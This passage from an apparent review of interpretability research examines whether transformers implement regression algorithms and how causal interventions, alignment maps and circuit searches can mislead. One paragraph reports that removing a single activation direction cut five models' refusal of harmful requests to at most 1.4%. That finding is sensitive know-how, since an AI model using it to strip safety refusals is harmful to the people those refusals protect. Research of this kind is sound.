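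The closest algorithm depended on the network's depth and on whether the labels contained noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, but matched it poorly. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. When the labels contained noise, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that minimises expected error, λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² that of the hidden weights. Akyürek and colleagues distinguished several algorithms within the training distribution, but did not test how far the matches hold outside it.

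### Gradient descent or something faster?

A deep transformer might reach the least-squares answer by performing one or more steps of an iterative method in each layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) that the method is not gradient descent. They trained a separate output step for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to compare its intermediate predictions with those of each candidate method.

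From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer advanced the prediction by roughly three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient-descent steps needed to match each successive layer grew exponentially, and some layers advanced the prediction as much as hundreds of steps would.

Fu and colleagues also used ill-conditioned data, in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. To see why this matters, suppose that S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, which measure the variation in a strong and a weak direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in w by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the eigenvalue for that direction. With η = 1, the error in the strong direction vanishes after one step. In the weak direction it shrinks by only 1% per step, so after 12 steps

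0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

of it remains. Larger steps do not help much. The error in the strong direction grows if η exceeds 2, and even the best fixed step size, about 1.98, leaves 79% of the error after 12 steps.

Newton's method is much faster because the corresponding factor squares at every iteration. If M starts as the identity matrix, k iterations give exactly the same w as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent with η = 1. Twelve iterations therefore match 4,096 steps, which leave almost no error.

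In the experiment, half of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix were 100 and half were 1. The eigenvectors changed with every prompt, so no fixed rescaling of the inputs could remove the difficulty. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The 12-layer transformer performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method.

This is strong evidence against a network that performs one ordinary gradient step per layer. It doesn't single out Newton's method, because the layers matched BFGS, another fast method, in a similar way. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also mention later research in which a variant of gradient descent mimicked Newton's method.

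A transformer with k + 8 layers can provably perform k iterations of Newton's method, so 12 layers have room for only four iterations under that construction. If the trained network does use Newton's method, it must implement it more compactly. The training and test prompts also came from the same distribution, so the success on ill-conditioned data does not show that the network would work on prompts from a different distribution.

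### Changing the scale of the problem

Multiplying every label in the prompt by 10 can rule out all four candidates at once. Each candidate's prediction is proportional to the labels as long as settings such as λ, η and the number of steps stay fixed, so the prediction should grow tenfold and its squared error a hundredfold. If the network's prediction does not grow tenfold, the test rules out all four, along with any unlisted algorithm that has the same property.

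Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to predict polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range. The comparison method is a version of ridge regression that can also fit curves. The average squared errors for straight lines were as follows.

| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Ridge regression with a polynomial kernel |
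|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000022 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.000094 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.00021 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.00067 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 |

Over the whole range, the comparison method's error grew by a factor of about 100, as it should, while the transformer's grew by a factor of about three million. In the last row, the transformer was not much better than always predicting zero, which would give an error of about 44. When Naim and colleagues multiplied the labels directly, the transformer's predictions grew more slowly than the labels.

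Standard transformers rescale the final activations to a limited size just before the output, and Naim and colleagues prove that this puts a ceiling on the prediction. The ceiling was not all that prevented the networks from giving correct large answers, because transformers trained without the final rescaling failed in much the same way, with an error of 35.98 in the widest range.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on problems with five unknowns, where a tenfold change of scale made a 12-layer transformer's error 10⁸ times larger. On familiar problems, adding layers at first reduced the error faster than extra steps of gradient descent, in line with the results of Fu and colleagues. But the error then levelled off at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient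 descent keeps improving until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, at an error about a million times smaller.

Other network designs can handle a change of scale much better than the standard transformer. Liu and colleagues trained networks built entirely from additions and multiplications to perform individual steps of gradient descent. When they applied one of these networks repeatedly, a change of scale increased its error 10,000 times less than it increased the standard transformer's.

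### Changing the direction of the problem

Other researchers kept the scale the same and changed which directions the inputs or hidden weights could take. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used 20-dimensional inputs but confined the training inputs to a 10-dimensional subspace. Least squares works equally well in the other ten dimensions because its formula is the same for every direction. The transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace but badly on inputs from the other ten dimensions.

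Hill and colleagues then considered least squares applied after deleting the unfamiliar part of each input. On inputs with both familiar and unfamiliar parts, its errors did not match the transformer's either. But training gives a network no information about how to handle directions that never occur, so its early layers might mix them with familiar ones before later layers apply something like least squares. The comparison does not rule this out, because deleting the unfamiliar part does not reproduce the mixing.

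Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that transformers can extrapolate if their training is broad enough. The hidden weights w formed a ten-dimensional vector of fixed length, so they lay on a sphere. Each network trained only on weights within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was about 120° or more, the network did well over the whole sphere, including almost directly opposite the centre of the training region. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°.

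Those networks' training had already covered most of the possibilities, because in ten dimensions the region within 120° of a given direction makes up about 94% of the sphere. The networks performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall to zero once there were enough examples to determine w.

When given few examples, networks trained on narrow regions did better than least squares inside their region, which suggests that they used information about where w was likely to be. The best way to use that information is the Bayesian estimate that assumes w lies in the training region. But networks trained on angles of 45° or more did better outside their region than this estimate could, so Goddard and colleagues rejected it as an exact description too.

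Researchers have also used optimisation to search for prompts that separate transformers from least squares. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) altered the examples in a prompt until one method gave a chosen wrong answer, then ran the other method on the same prompt. When the search changed the example inputs, prompts designed to mislead least squares misled transformers more effectively than prompts designed to mislead transformers misled least squares. If the two computed the same function, every such prompt would mislead both.

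*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that this research also showed that such prompts transfer poorly between transformers trained from different random starting points. Transformers may therefore not all use the same algorithm for this task, even when they all do it well.

### Where the regression dispute stands

None of the four original candidate algorithms accounts for a standard transformer's predictions on both familiar and rescaled prompts. On familiar prompts, least squares closely approximates the predictions of deep networks, and the layer-by-layer evidence favours a method that converges faster than ordinary gradient descent.

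Gradient descent has better support in simplified transformers. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that one such network learns to perform repeated steps of gradient descent when it writes out its intermediate estimates of w. The result extends to new input distributions if every eigenvalue λ of their covariance matrix satisfies

δ/η ≤ λ ≤ (2 − δ)/η

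for some positive constant δ. Within this range, 1 − ηλ stays between −1 and 1, so gradient descent itself converges. The guarantee therefore has the same kind of limit as the algorithm.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) describes another simplified transformer that repeats its computation several times before answering. Training it with more repetitions moved it towards general gradient descent and improved its results off-distribution. Its error on the training distribution remained zero, so that error could not have revealed the change. For trained transformers in general, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the experimental evidence for gradient descent as still unclear.

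### When the network matches no candidate

One response to a failed match is to limit the claim. A pocket calculator that adds correctly up to eight digits still adds, and a transformer might perform least squares only for labels of moderate size. Some limit is unavoidable in a network whose final rescaling caps its output. But whoever makes the claim needs to specify the range before the test, or they could exclude every failure afterwards. They also need to specify a precision, since the transformers that Liu and colleagues tested stopped improving even on familiar problems.

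Another response is to add a candidate that explains the errors, as Li and colleagues did with FIRST-SYMBOL. Attempts in regression have been less successful so far. Least squares with a ceiling on the output looked plausible until Naim and colleagues removed the ceiling, and least squares without the unfamiliar directions failed on mixed inputs. Any new candidate also needs new tests, because researchers chose it to fit the old ones.

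If no better candidate is available, an experimenter can report the closest one and its remaining error. The ranking may depend on the inputs, as it did in the vision experiments, where the candidates that did best overall were beaten on ordinary images. The closest candidate may also fail to predict the network's output on the next unfamiliar input.

Searching only for inputs on which the listed candidates disagree can miss the most revealing ones. When a prompt contains enough noise-free examples, least squares and the fully converged iterative methods all give the correct answer, even when the labels are multiplied by 10. The elimination procedure would never choose such a prompt, because these candidates agree on it. Yet the transformer's answers to prompts of this kind differed from theirs, which ruled out all of them.

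## Can experiments inside the network settle what its outputs leave open?

Two algorithms that produce the same output on every input may still produce different outputs if an experimenter changes an intermediate result.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two small circuits. Each takes two pairs of objects and should output true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

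- The two-step circuit computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches). It outputs true if B₁ = B₂.
- The direct circuit computes the answer, D₂, from all four objects at once and outputs it. It also computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, but never uses it.

Both circuits give the correct output on every input. Suppose both pairs match and the experimenter sets the value for "the first pair matches" to false. The two-step circuit then compares false with true and outputs false, while the direct circuit still outputs true. An interchange intervention can make this kind of change in a trained network.

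### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He and colleagues worked out when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about how a system computes. Their theory uses these terms:

- θ is the system's mechanism, the set of probabilities that govern how its state changes.
- F(θ) > c is the claim, where F is a number that depends on the mechanism, such as how often a swap of activations has a predicted effect.
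- H is the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false.
- An action a is one type of experiment: put the system in some state, let it run and record part of the result. P(θ, a) is the probability distribution of what the experimenter records.
- w(a) is the share of trials that use action a.

The information distance from the mechanism to the nearest one that falsifies the claim is

D*(θ) = max over w of [ inf over θ′ in H of Σ w(a) · KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a)) ],

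where the sum is over the actions and "inf" means the smallest value, or the limit if there is no smallest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much evidence an average trial gives against θ′ when θ is the truth. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

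Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. If D* = 0, no procedure that respects this limit can assert the claim with probability above α, even when the claim is true and the number of trials is unlimited. If D* is positive, any procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. He and colleagues also prove that a procedure can approach this minimum as α shrinks, without knowing the mechanism in advance, by choosing each experiment in light of the results so far.

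For example, suppose a candidate algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap, and we want to show that it predicts more than 99% of them. The hardest alternative to rule out is a mechanism for which it predicts exactly 99%. Each correct prediction gives ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, of evidence against that alternative. Rejecting it at α = 0.05 takes ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, so we need about 300 trials.

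If the supply of possible swaps is unlimited, no number of random swaps can certify the stronger claim that the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. The alternatives include mechanisms for which its prediction fails once in a million swaps, once in a billion, and so on, with no smallest failure rate.

### When outputs carry no evidence

For the two systems mentioned earlier with identical outputs, one with feedback loops and one without, D* = 0 if experiments can only set the input and read the output. In the looped network, each of four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with occasional errors. After two steps, the first unit has received its own starting value by three routes and each other unit's starting value by two. Two copies of the same value cancel in this computation, so only the first unit's own starting value remains. With the errors included,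 the unit ends at its starting value 57.8% of the time.

A chain that copies a value twice, with 69.7% reliability each time, does the same. The final value is right if both copies succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The outputs match only at a delay of two steps, so reading them after one or three steps would reveal a difference. However, He and colleagues prove that for any network with loops and any one delay, some larger network without loops has the same outputs at that delay.

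Recording activity inside the network may not be enough either if the experimenter can see only some of the units. In one five-unit network, two units were hidden from the experimenter. Each unit has a fidelity, which is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it never makes an error. Recordings of the three visible units depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities, so fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 can't be distinguished from 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recording. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by setting one hidden unit to a chosen value.

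### Accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues then trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which of a network's six hidden units carried this information, the researchers let it read three symbols, replaced the values of some units with the values those units had after a different three-symbol start, and let it read three more. The swap succeeded if the network answered as though it had read the other start. There are only 512 combinations of two starts and an ending, so they could calculate the success rate exactly for every set of units.

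Circuit size here means the smallest number of units whose swap succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had one of three units, and one had one of four units, so perfect accuracy did not determine circuit size.

By the same standard, the name-choosing task (IOI) required three attention heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. These counts depend on the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the best pairs in two of the other models succeeded 90.5% and 90.7%. Raising the threshold to 91% would add a head to each of these three circuits.

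Certification also takes more trials when the true success rate is close to the threshold, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Certifying that three heads were enough in GPT-2 small took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In one of the other models, whose best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, certifying that two were enough took 391.

### What the certificates for language models establish

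He and colleagues also tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the sets of heads that might support it and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

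Each of the 220 claims is that, for some set of at most k heads, replacing the heads' outputs at the last word with those from another prompt makes the model favor that prompt's answer more than a stated share of the time. The researchers also certified 118 claims that no smaller set is enough. This took much more work for pairs of heads, because they had to rule out every pair.

None of these claims identifies an algorithm. In IOI, a model that picks the rarer name and one that tracks who is speaking would both need attention heads to bring the chosen name to the last position, so swapping the outputs of those heads would change the answer in both cases. A certificate that three heads are enough is consistent with both procedures. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change an earlier result that only one procedure uses, such as how often each name has occurred, or use a prompt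 for which they give different answers.

The same limit applies to a safety test in the study. He and colleagues certified that each of five models refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once a single direction is removed from its activations. Before the removal, the models refused between 65% and 91% of these requests, and afterward they refused at most 1.4%. This shows that refusal depends on that direction, but it doesn't show how the models decide that a request is harmful.

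### Using internal mechanisms to predict errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when it will be wrong on unfamiliar prompts. For each of five tasks, they located the variables of a previously proposed algorithm in the activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model is asked whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the algorithm compares the price with each bound.

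Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a test prompt that the model might have answered incorrectly. It copies the activations for one of the algorithm's variables from that prompt into several prompts the model has answered correctly. The score is the share of these swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the test prompt and reached its answer in some other way.

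Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activations. When the classifier has low confidence in the value, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained to predict correctness directly from activations. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for four of the ten unfamiliar settings. For the confidence score and counterfactual simulation, it gives the best version in each setting.

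| Change from familiar prompts | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice with a distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. The ordinary probe did better on familiar price questions, scoring 0.955 against 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. Scores on familiar prompts therefore did not correctly predict which method would be more reliable elsewhere.

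The advantage was small where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, counterfactual simulation scored slightly below the model's own confidence. Some activations in early layers had a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) but still predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes the variables in those layers correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

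These results are evidence that the proposed variables matter outside the familiar prompts. But Huang and colleagues did not compare the algorithm they used for each task with alternatives, so another algorithm with similar variables might have predicted errors just as well.

### Can a flexible enough map make any algorithm fit?

All these swaps depend on an alignment map, and a map that is too flexible can create a false match. For example, in the direct circuit from the start of this section, we can keep the first inner value, so that B₁ = D₁, and define B₂ as true when D₁ = D₂.

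| D₁ | D₂ (the output) | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | true |

This recoding, from Geiger and colleagues, is reversible, and the output is true exactly when B₁ = B₂. Changing B₁ from true to false while keeping B₂ true moves the circuit from the first row to the last, which also changes D₂ and therefore the output. With this recoding, the direct circuit passes the test that distinguished it from the two-step circuit.

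Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible in general. If analysts may use any reversible map in each layer, they can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations.
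4. The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. The third means that, after any swap, the map can supply activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map itself can carry out the algorithm, whatever the network does.

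The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. They trained a small three-layer network to compare pairs of objects. When they used only rotations and similar simple maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the third layer much worse than the first. With flexible maps, which were small neural networks, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly. A flexible map even reached an IIA above 80% on a network whose weights were still random.

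The results for language models were more extreme. On IOI, flexible maps gave a perfect or nearly perfect IIA for Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the high IIA cannot reflect an algorithm they used to do it. In the largest model, the fit of simple maps improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout.

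One defence is to test the map on different inputs from those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map with one set of names and found that its IIA was low when they tested it with another. The same kind of map had worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to be different enough.

Another defence is to restrict which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of maps, and argue that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for, especially prediction and generalisation. They note that a rotation was enough to find the two-step algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs.

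The theory of He and colleagues can help decide between rival algorithms only if the allowed maps are restricted. If analysts may search all reversible maps, there can be a map that aligns each rival with the network, so certifying that one exists favours neither. The experimenter should fix a map for each rival, then test each rival with its map on new swaps. Erramilli (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Tomography* that choosing what to intervene on is itself a hypothesis, so a failed test may count against the map rather than the algorithm.

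### False matches with simple maps

Restricting maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple map can combine two unrelated directions in the activations, one that varies with some property of the input and one that affects the output. Moving the activations along a mixture of the two makes the input property appear to control the output.

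In one thought experiment, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but isn't connected to anything later in the model. The neuron's value, x, is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The value along another direction, y, controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when y is negative and "are" when it is positive. For both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", y is −1.

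The experimenter can also use the coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, which rotate x and y and change their scale. The values are u = −3 and v = −1 for the man, and u = 1 and v = 3 for the woman. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = 1 and v = −1, so x = 0 and y = 1, and the model now writes "are". Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

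The researchers found a map with this kind of effect in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. That algorithm is implausible, since the model normally writes "is" in both sentences. But they found a similar problem with a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one into the tens column. Copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

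Rotations could not locate this variable. Adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions produced swaps with the predicted effect, but two checks suggested that the match was false:

- The researchers moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For a genuine feature, which controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own output.
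- Deleting both dimensions reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need them, although other components might have compensated.

A map of the same kind could also change the answer by amounts other than 10 depending on whether there is a carry, so the swaps would have supported algorithms that get addition wrong. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable.

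### Do interventions disturb what they measure?

Interventions can also mislead even when the map is not in doubt. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes signals that the components inside may depend on. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x + s), where x comes from inside the circuit and varies from −3 to 3, and s comes from outside and is normally 5. The unit then passes on every change in x. If ablation sets s to 0, the unit outputs 0 whenever x is negative, so the circuit loses information it normally carries. A worse circuit that relies less on s could then score higher.

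*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* calls this change in operating conditions "context distortion". The study took circuits that four automated search methods had found for four tasks in pre-trained language models, and compared pairs of equal size. It counted one circuit as better if it matched the full model's behaviour more often on held-out prompts. With ordinary resampling, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

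Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of less than two percentage points in held-out performance, but they could be much larger with other ablations. When the researchers edited a known circuit for the greater-than task and replaced outside signals with zero, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 26 points.

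To check whether the altered signals were responsible, the researchers selected 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts not used to choose which signals to restore. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

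This is good evidence that context distortion causes some of the errors, but it doesn't provide a ready-made way to correct them. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and looked for one that favoured the circuit they already knew to be better. Their measure of which circuit was better also used resampling, so context distortion affected it too.

The tests by He and colleagues replaced the outputs of only a few heads and let the rest of the model run as usual, so this objection affects them less than it does tests that ablate everything outside a circuit. But the swapped values still come from a different prompt, and the resulting combination may be one that no ordinary prompt would produce. Checking whether the altered activations look normal will not catch every problem, because a false match like the one for addition can move them to a state the model reaches on other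 inputs.

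## Can one network follow different algorithms on different inputs?

A candidate algorithm with an IIA of 80% may be roughly right across all inputs, with scattered failures, or exactly right on most inputs and wrong on the rest.

Take ten inputs. Each can be the base or the source for any of the other nine, so there are 90 possible swaps.

- In one network, nine of the inputs work perfectly with each other, but all 18 swaps that involve the tenth fail.
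- In another network, the ten inputs can be arranged in a line so that swaps fail only between neighbours. There are nine neighbouring pairs and two directions for each, so again 18 swaps fail.

Both networks have an IIA of 72/90, or 80%. In the first, the algorithm holds exactly on nine of the ten inputs, so the obvious next step is to examine how the tenth differs. In the second, six different sets of inputs tie for the largest without failures, each with five inputs.

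The contrast grows with the number of inputs. If swaps among 1,000 inputs failed independently 20% of the time, the largest set without a failure would have about 20 inputs. If all the failures came from one group of inputs, the largest set would have nearly 900.

### Assigning inputs to candidates

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* looks for such sets of inputs and gives each its own candidate algorithm. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which makes 1,000 possible inputs. Each candidate had one inner variable, which held one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The last option is trivial because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer.

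The first four layers kept the three numbers separate, and layer 11 held only the complete sum. In between, every informative candidate fitted only partly. The researchers therefore divided up the inputs with a greedy search:

1. For each candidate, draw a graph with one node per input. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps work in both directions, 0.5 if they work in one, and 0 if they work in neither.
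2. Go through the inputs from the best connected to the worst, adding each one as long as the average edge weight stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Give the largest set found to its candidate, remove those inputs and repeat.
4. Leave the remaining inputs to the trivial candidate.

The average edge weight is the IIA within the set. Raising the threshold makes the explanation more faithful but usually leaves more inputs unexplained. In the ten-input example, a threshold of 100% covers nine inputs in the first network and at most five in the second, while a threshold of 80% covers all ten in both.

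For addition, combinations in layer 7 covered more inputs than single candidates when the IIA had to be at least 90%, but not when it had to be only 80%. A second task was to determine whether expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)" were true, with 64 possible inputs. At a perfect IIA in layer 10, no single candidate covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

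These mixtures could come from a single algorithm that runs faster on some inputs than on others. In the combination that covered 75%, layer 10 held an operator not yet applied to X for some inputs, and the result of applying it for others. Checking whether that result appears a layer or two later for the slower inputs would help settle whether there is one algorithm or two.

The scores are also inflated, because the search picks the sets using the same swaps it then scores. The search ignores swaps between inputs in different sets, which make up half of all swaps if there are two sets of equal size. It returns a list of inputs for each candidate, but no rule for assigning a new input to a candidate.

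### Using the failures to find a missing variable

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar graph but use the sets of inputs to find what is wrong with a hypothesis. They connect two inputs only if every swap between them works in both directions, and look for sets in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to.

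The researchers' simplest test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are the results of three comparisons between symbols. The network was correct 99.7% of the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that one location in layer 7 held the final answer. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 78%.

The sets showed that the location tracked only c. When "a and b" is false, the answer is the same as c, so c can be mistaken for the answer. A short calculation shows how high an IIA this mistake can produce. Each comparison is true half the time. A swap replaces the base's c with the source's but keeps the base's a and b, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer.

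| "a and b" in the base | "a and b" in the source | Share of swaps | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | All |
| True | True | 1/16 | All |
| False | True | 3/16 | Half |
| True | False | 3/16 | Half |

The total is 13/16, or 81%, close to the measured 78%. Swaps within each set always match, and all the failures are between sets.

Li, Tan and colleagues then added "a and b" as a separate variable and found a location that matched it almost perfectly. When they repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker match for "a and b", they separated out "a". They ended with one formula for all inputs, so the split came from a missing variable rather than a second algorithm.

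They conclude that the network computes "(a and b) or c" rather than "(a or c) and (b or c)", although the two formulas give the same answer on every input. Their successful search for "a and b" supports this. But the only searches they report are for a, b, c and "a and b". A fair comparison would also search for "a or c" and "b or c".

### A boundary that predicts new prompts

Li, Tan and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from there.

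Among 512 prompts that the model answered correctly, only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. If the passing pairs had been scattered at random, the largest set in which every pair passed would have had about eight prompts. The procedure instead found a large set, mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one. The hypothesis worked poorly for questions about the six statements in between, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had already found by checking each position.

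A classifier given only the position of the relevant statement learned this boundary, and the IIA was 90% on new prompts that it placed in the good set. With a classifier that used features of the model's activations, the IIA was 98%, so the activations carry information about where the hypothesis works beyond the statement's position.

Their last example shows that a set can score well simply because all its inputs have the same answer. They looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a set of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. Within each set, a correct swap leaves the answer unchanged, so swapping activations that the model ignores would also score nearly 100%. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the method failed to isolate language in general. The high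 scores within the sets are not evidence that it isolated English or Spanish either.

A set is informative only if it contains swaps that should change the answer. The logic task has the same weakness when "a and b" is true, because the answer is then always true.

### When circuits for one task fail on another version

Circuit searches can also hide a mixture, because they usually average each edge's importance over all the examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by combining two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, into one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the combined dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

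Most of this circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the other two circuits: 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A high score on a varied dataset is therefore compatible with several mechanisms.

The researchers suspect that something similar happens within single tasks, since circuits for one version of a task often fail on another. The evidence is strongest for the seven of their 136 pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version. Where only one circuit worked on both versions, the network may use different mechanisms for them, or one version may need more of the same mechanism.

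The box task also shows little sign of a sharp boundary. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had an edge overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.60 to 0.76. As the positions got further apart, the overlap fell steadily, reaching 0.41 for the first and eighth, and the circuits worked less well on each other's questions. Two algorithms with a switch between them would more naturally produce a sudden drop.

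The researchers then tried to find the groups without the labels by clustering examples according to which edges mattered for each, though they still specified the number of versions. In the seven clearest pairs, the clusters largely separated the two versions, and in four of those pairs each resulting circuit worked on a different version. Random groupings produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

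### When different circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches a different conclusion about a smaller change to the inputs. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to copy the target. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

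The circuits looked somewhat specialised. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found only for one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other conditions:

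transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the band itself).

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, so the gain on other bands was 97% as large. This ratio was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. The paper calls this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits differ but the differences do not serve different inputs. Most of the band-specific edges did not recur when the researchers repeated the search on new examples from the same band.

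A test like this is convincing only if it can detect real specialisation. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. After one cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to look up the query in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not table lookup, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers ran the full circuit analysis on these six.

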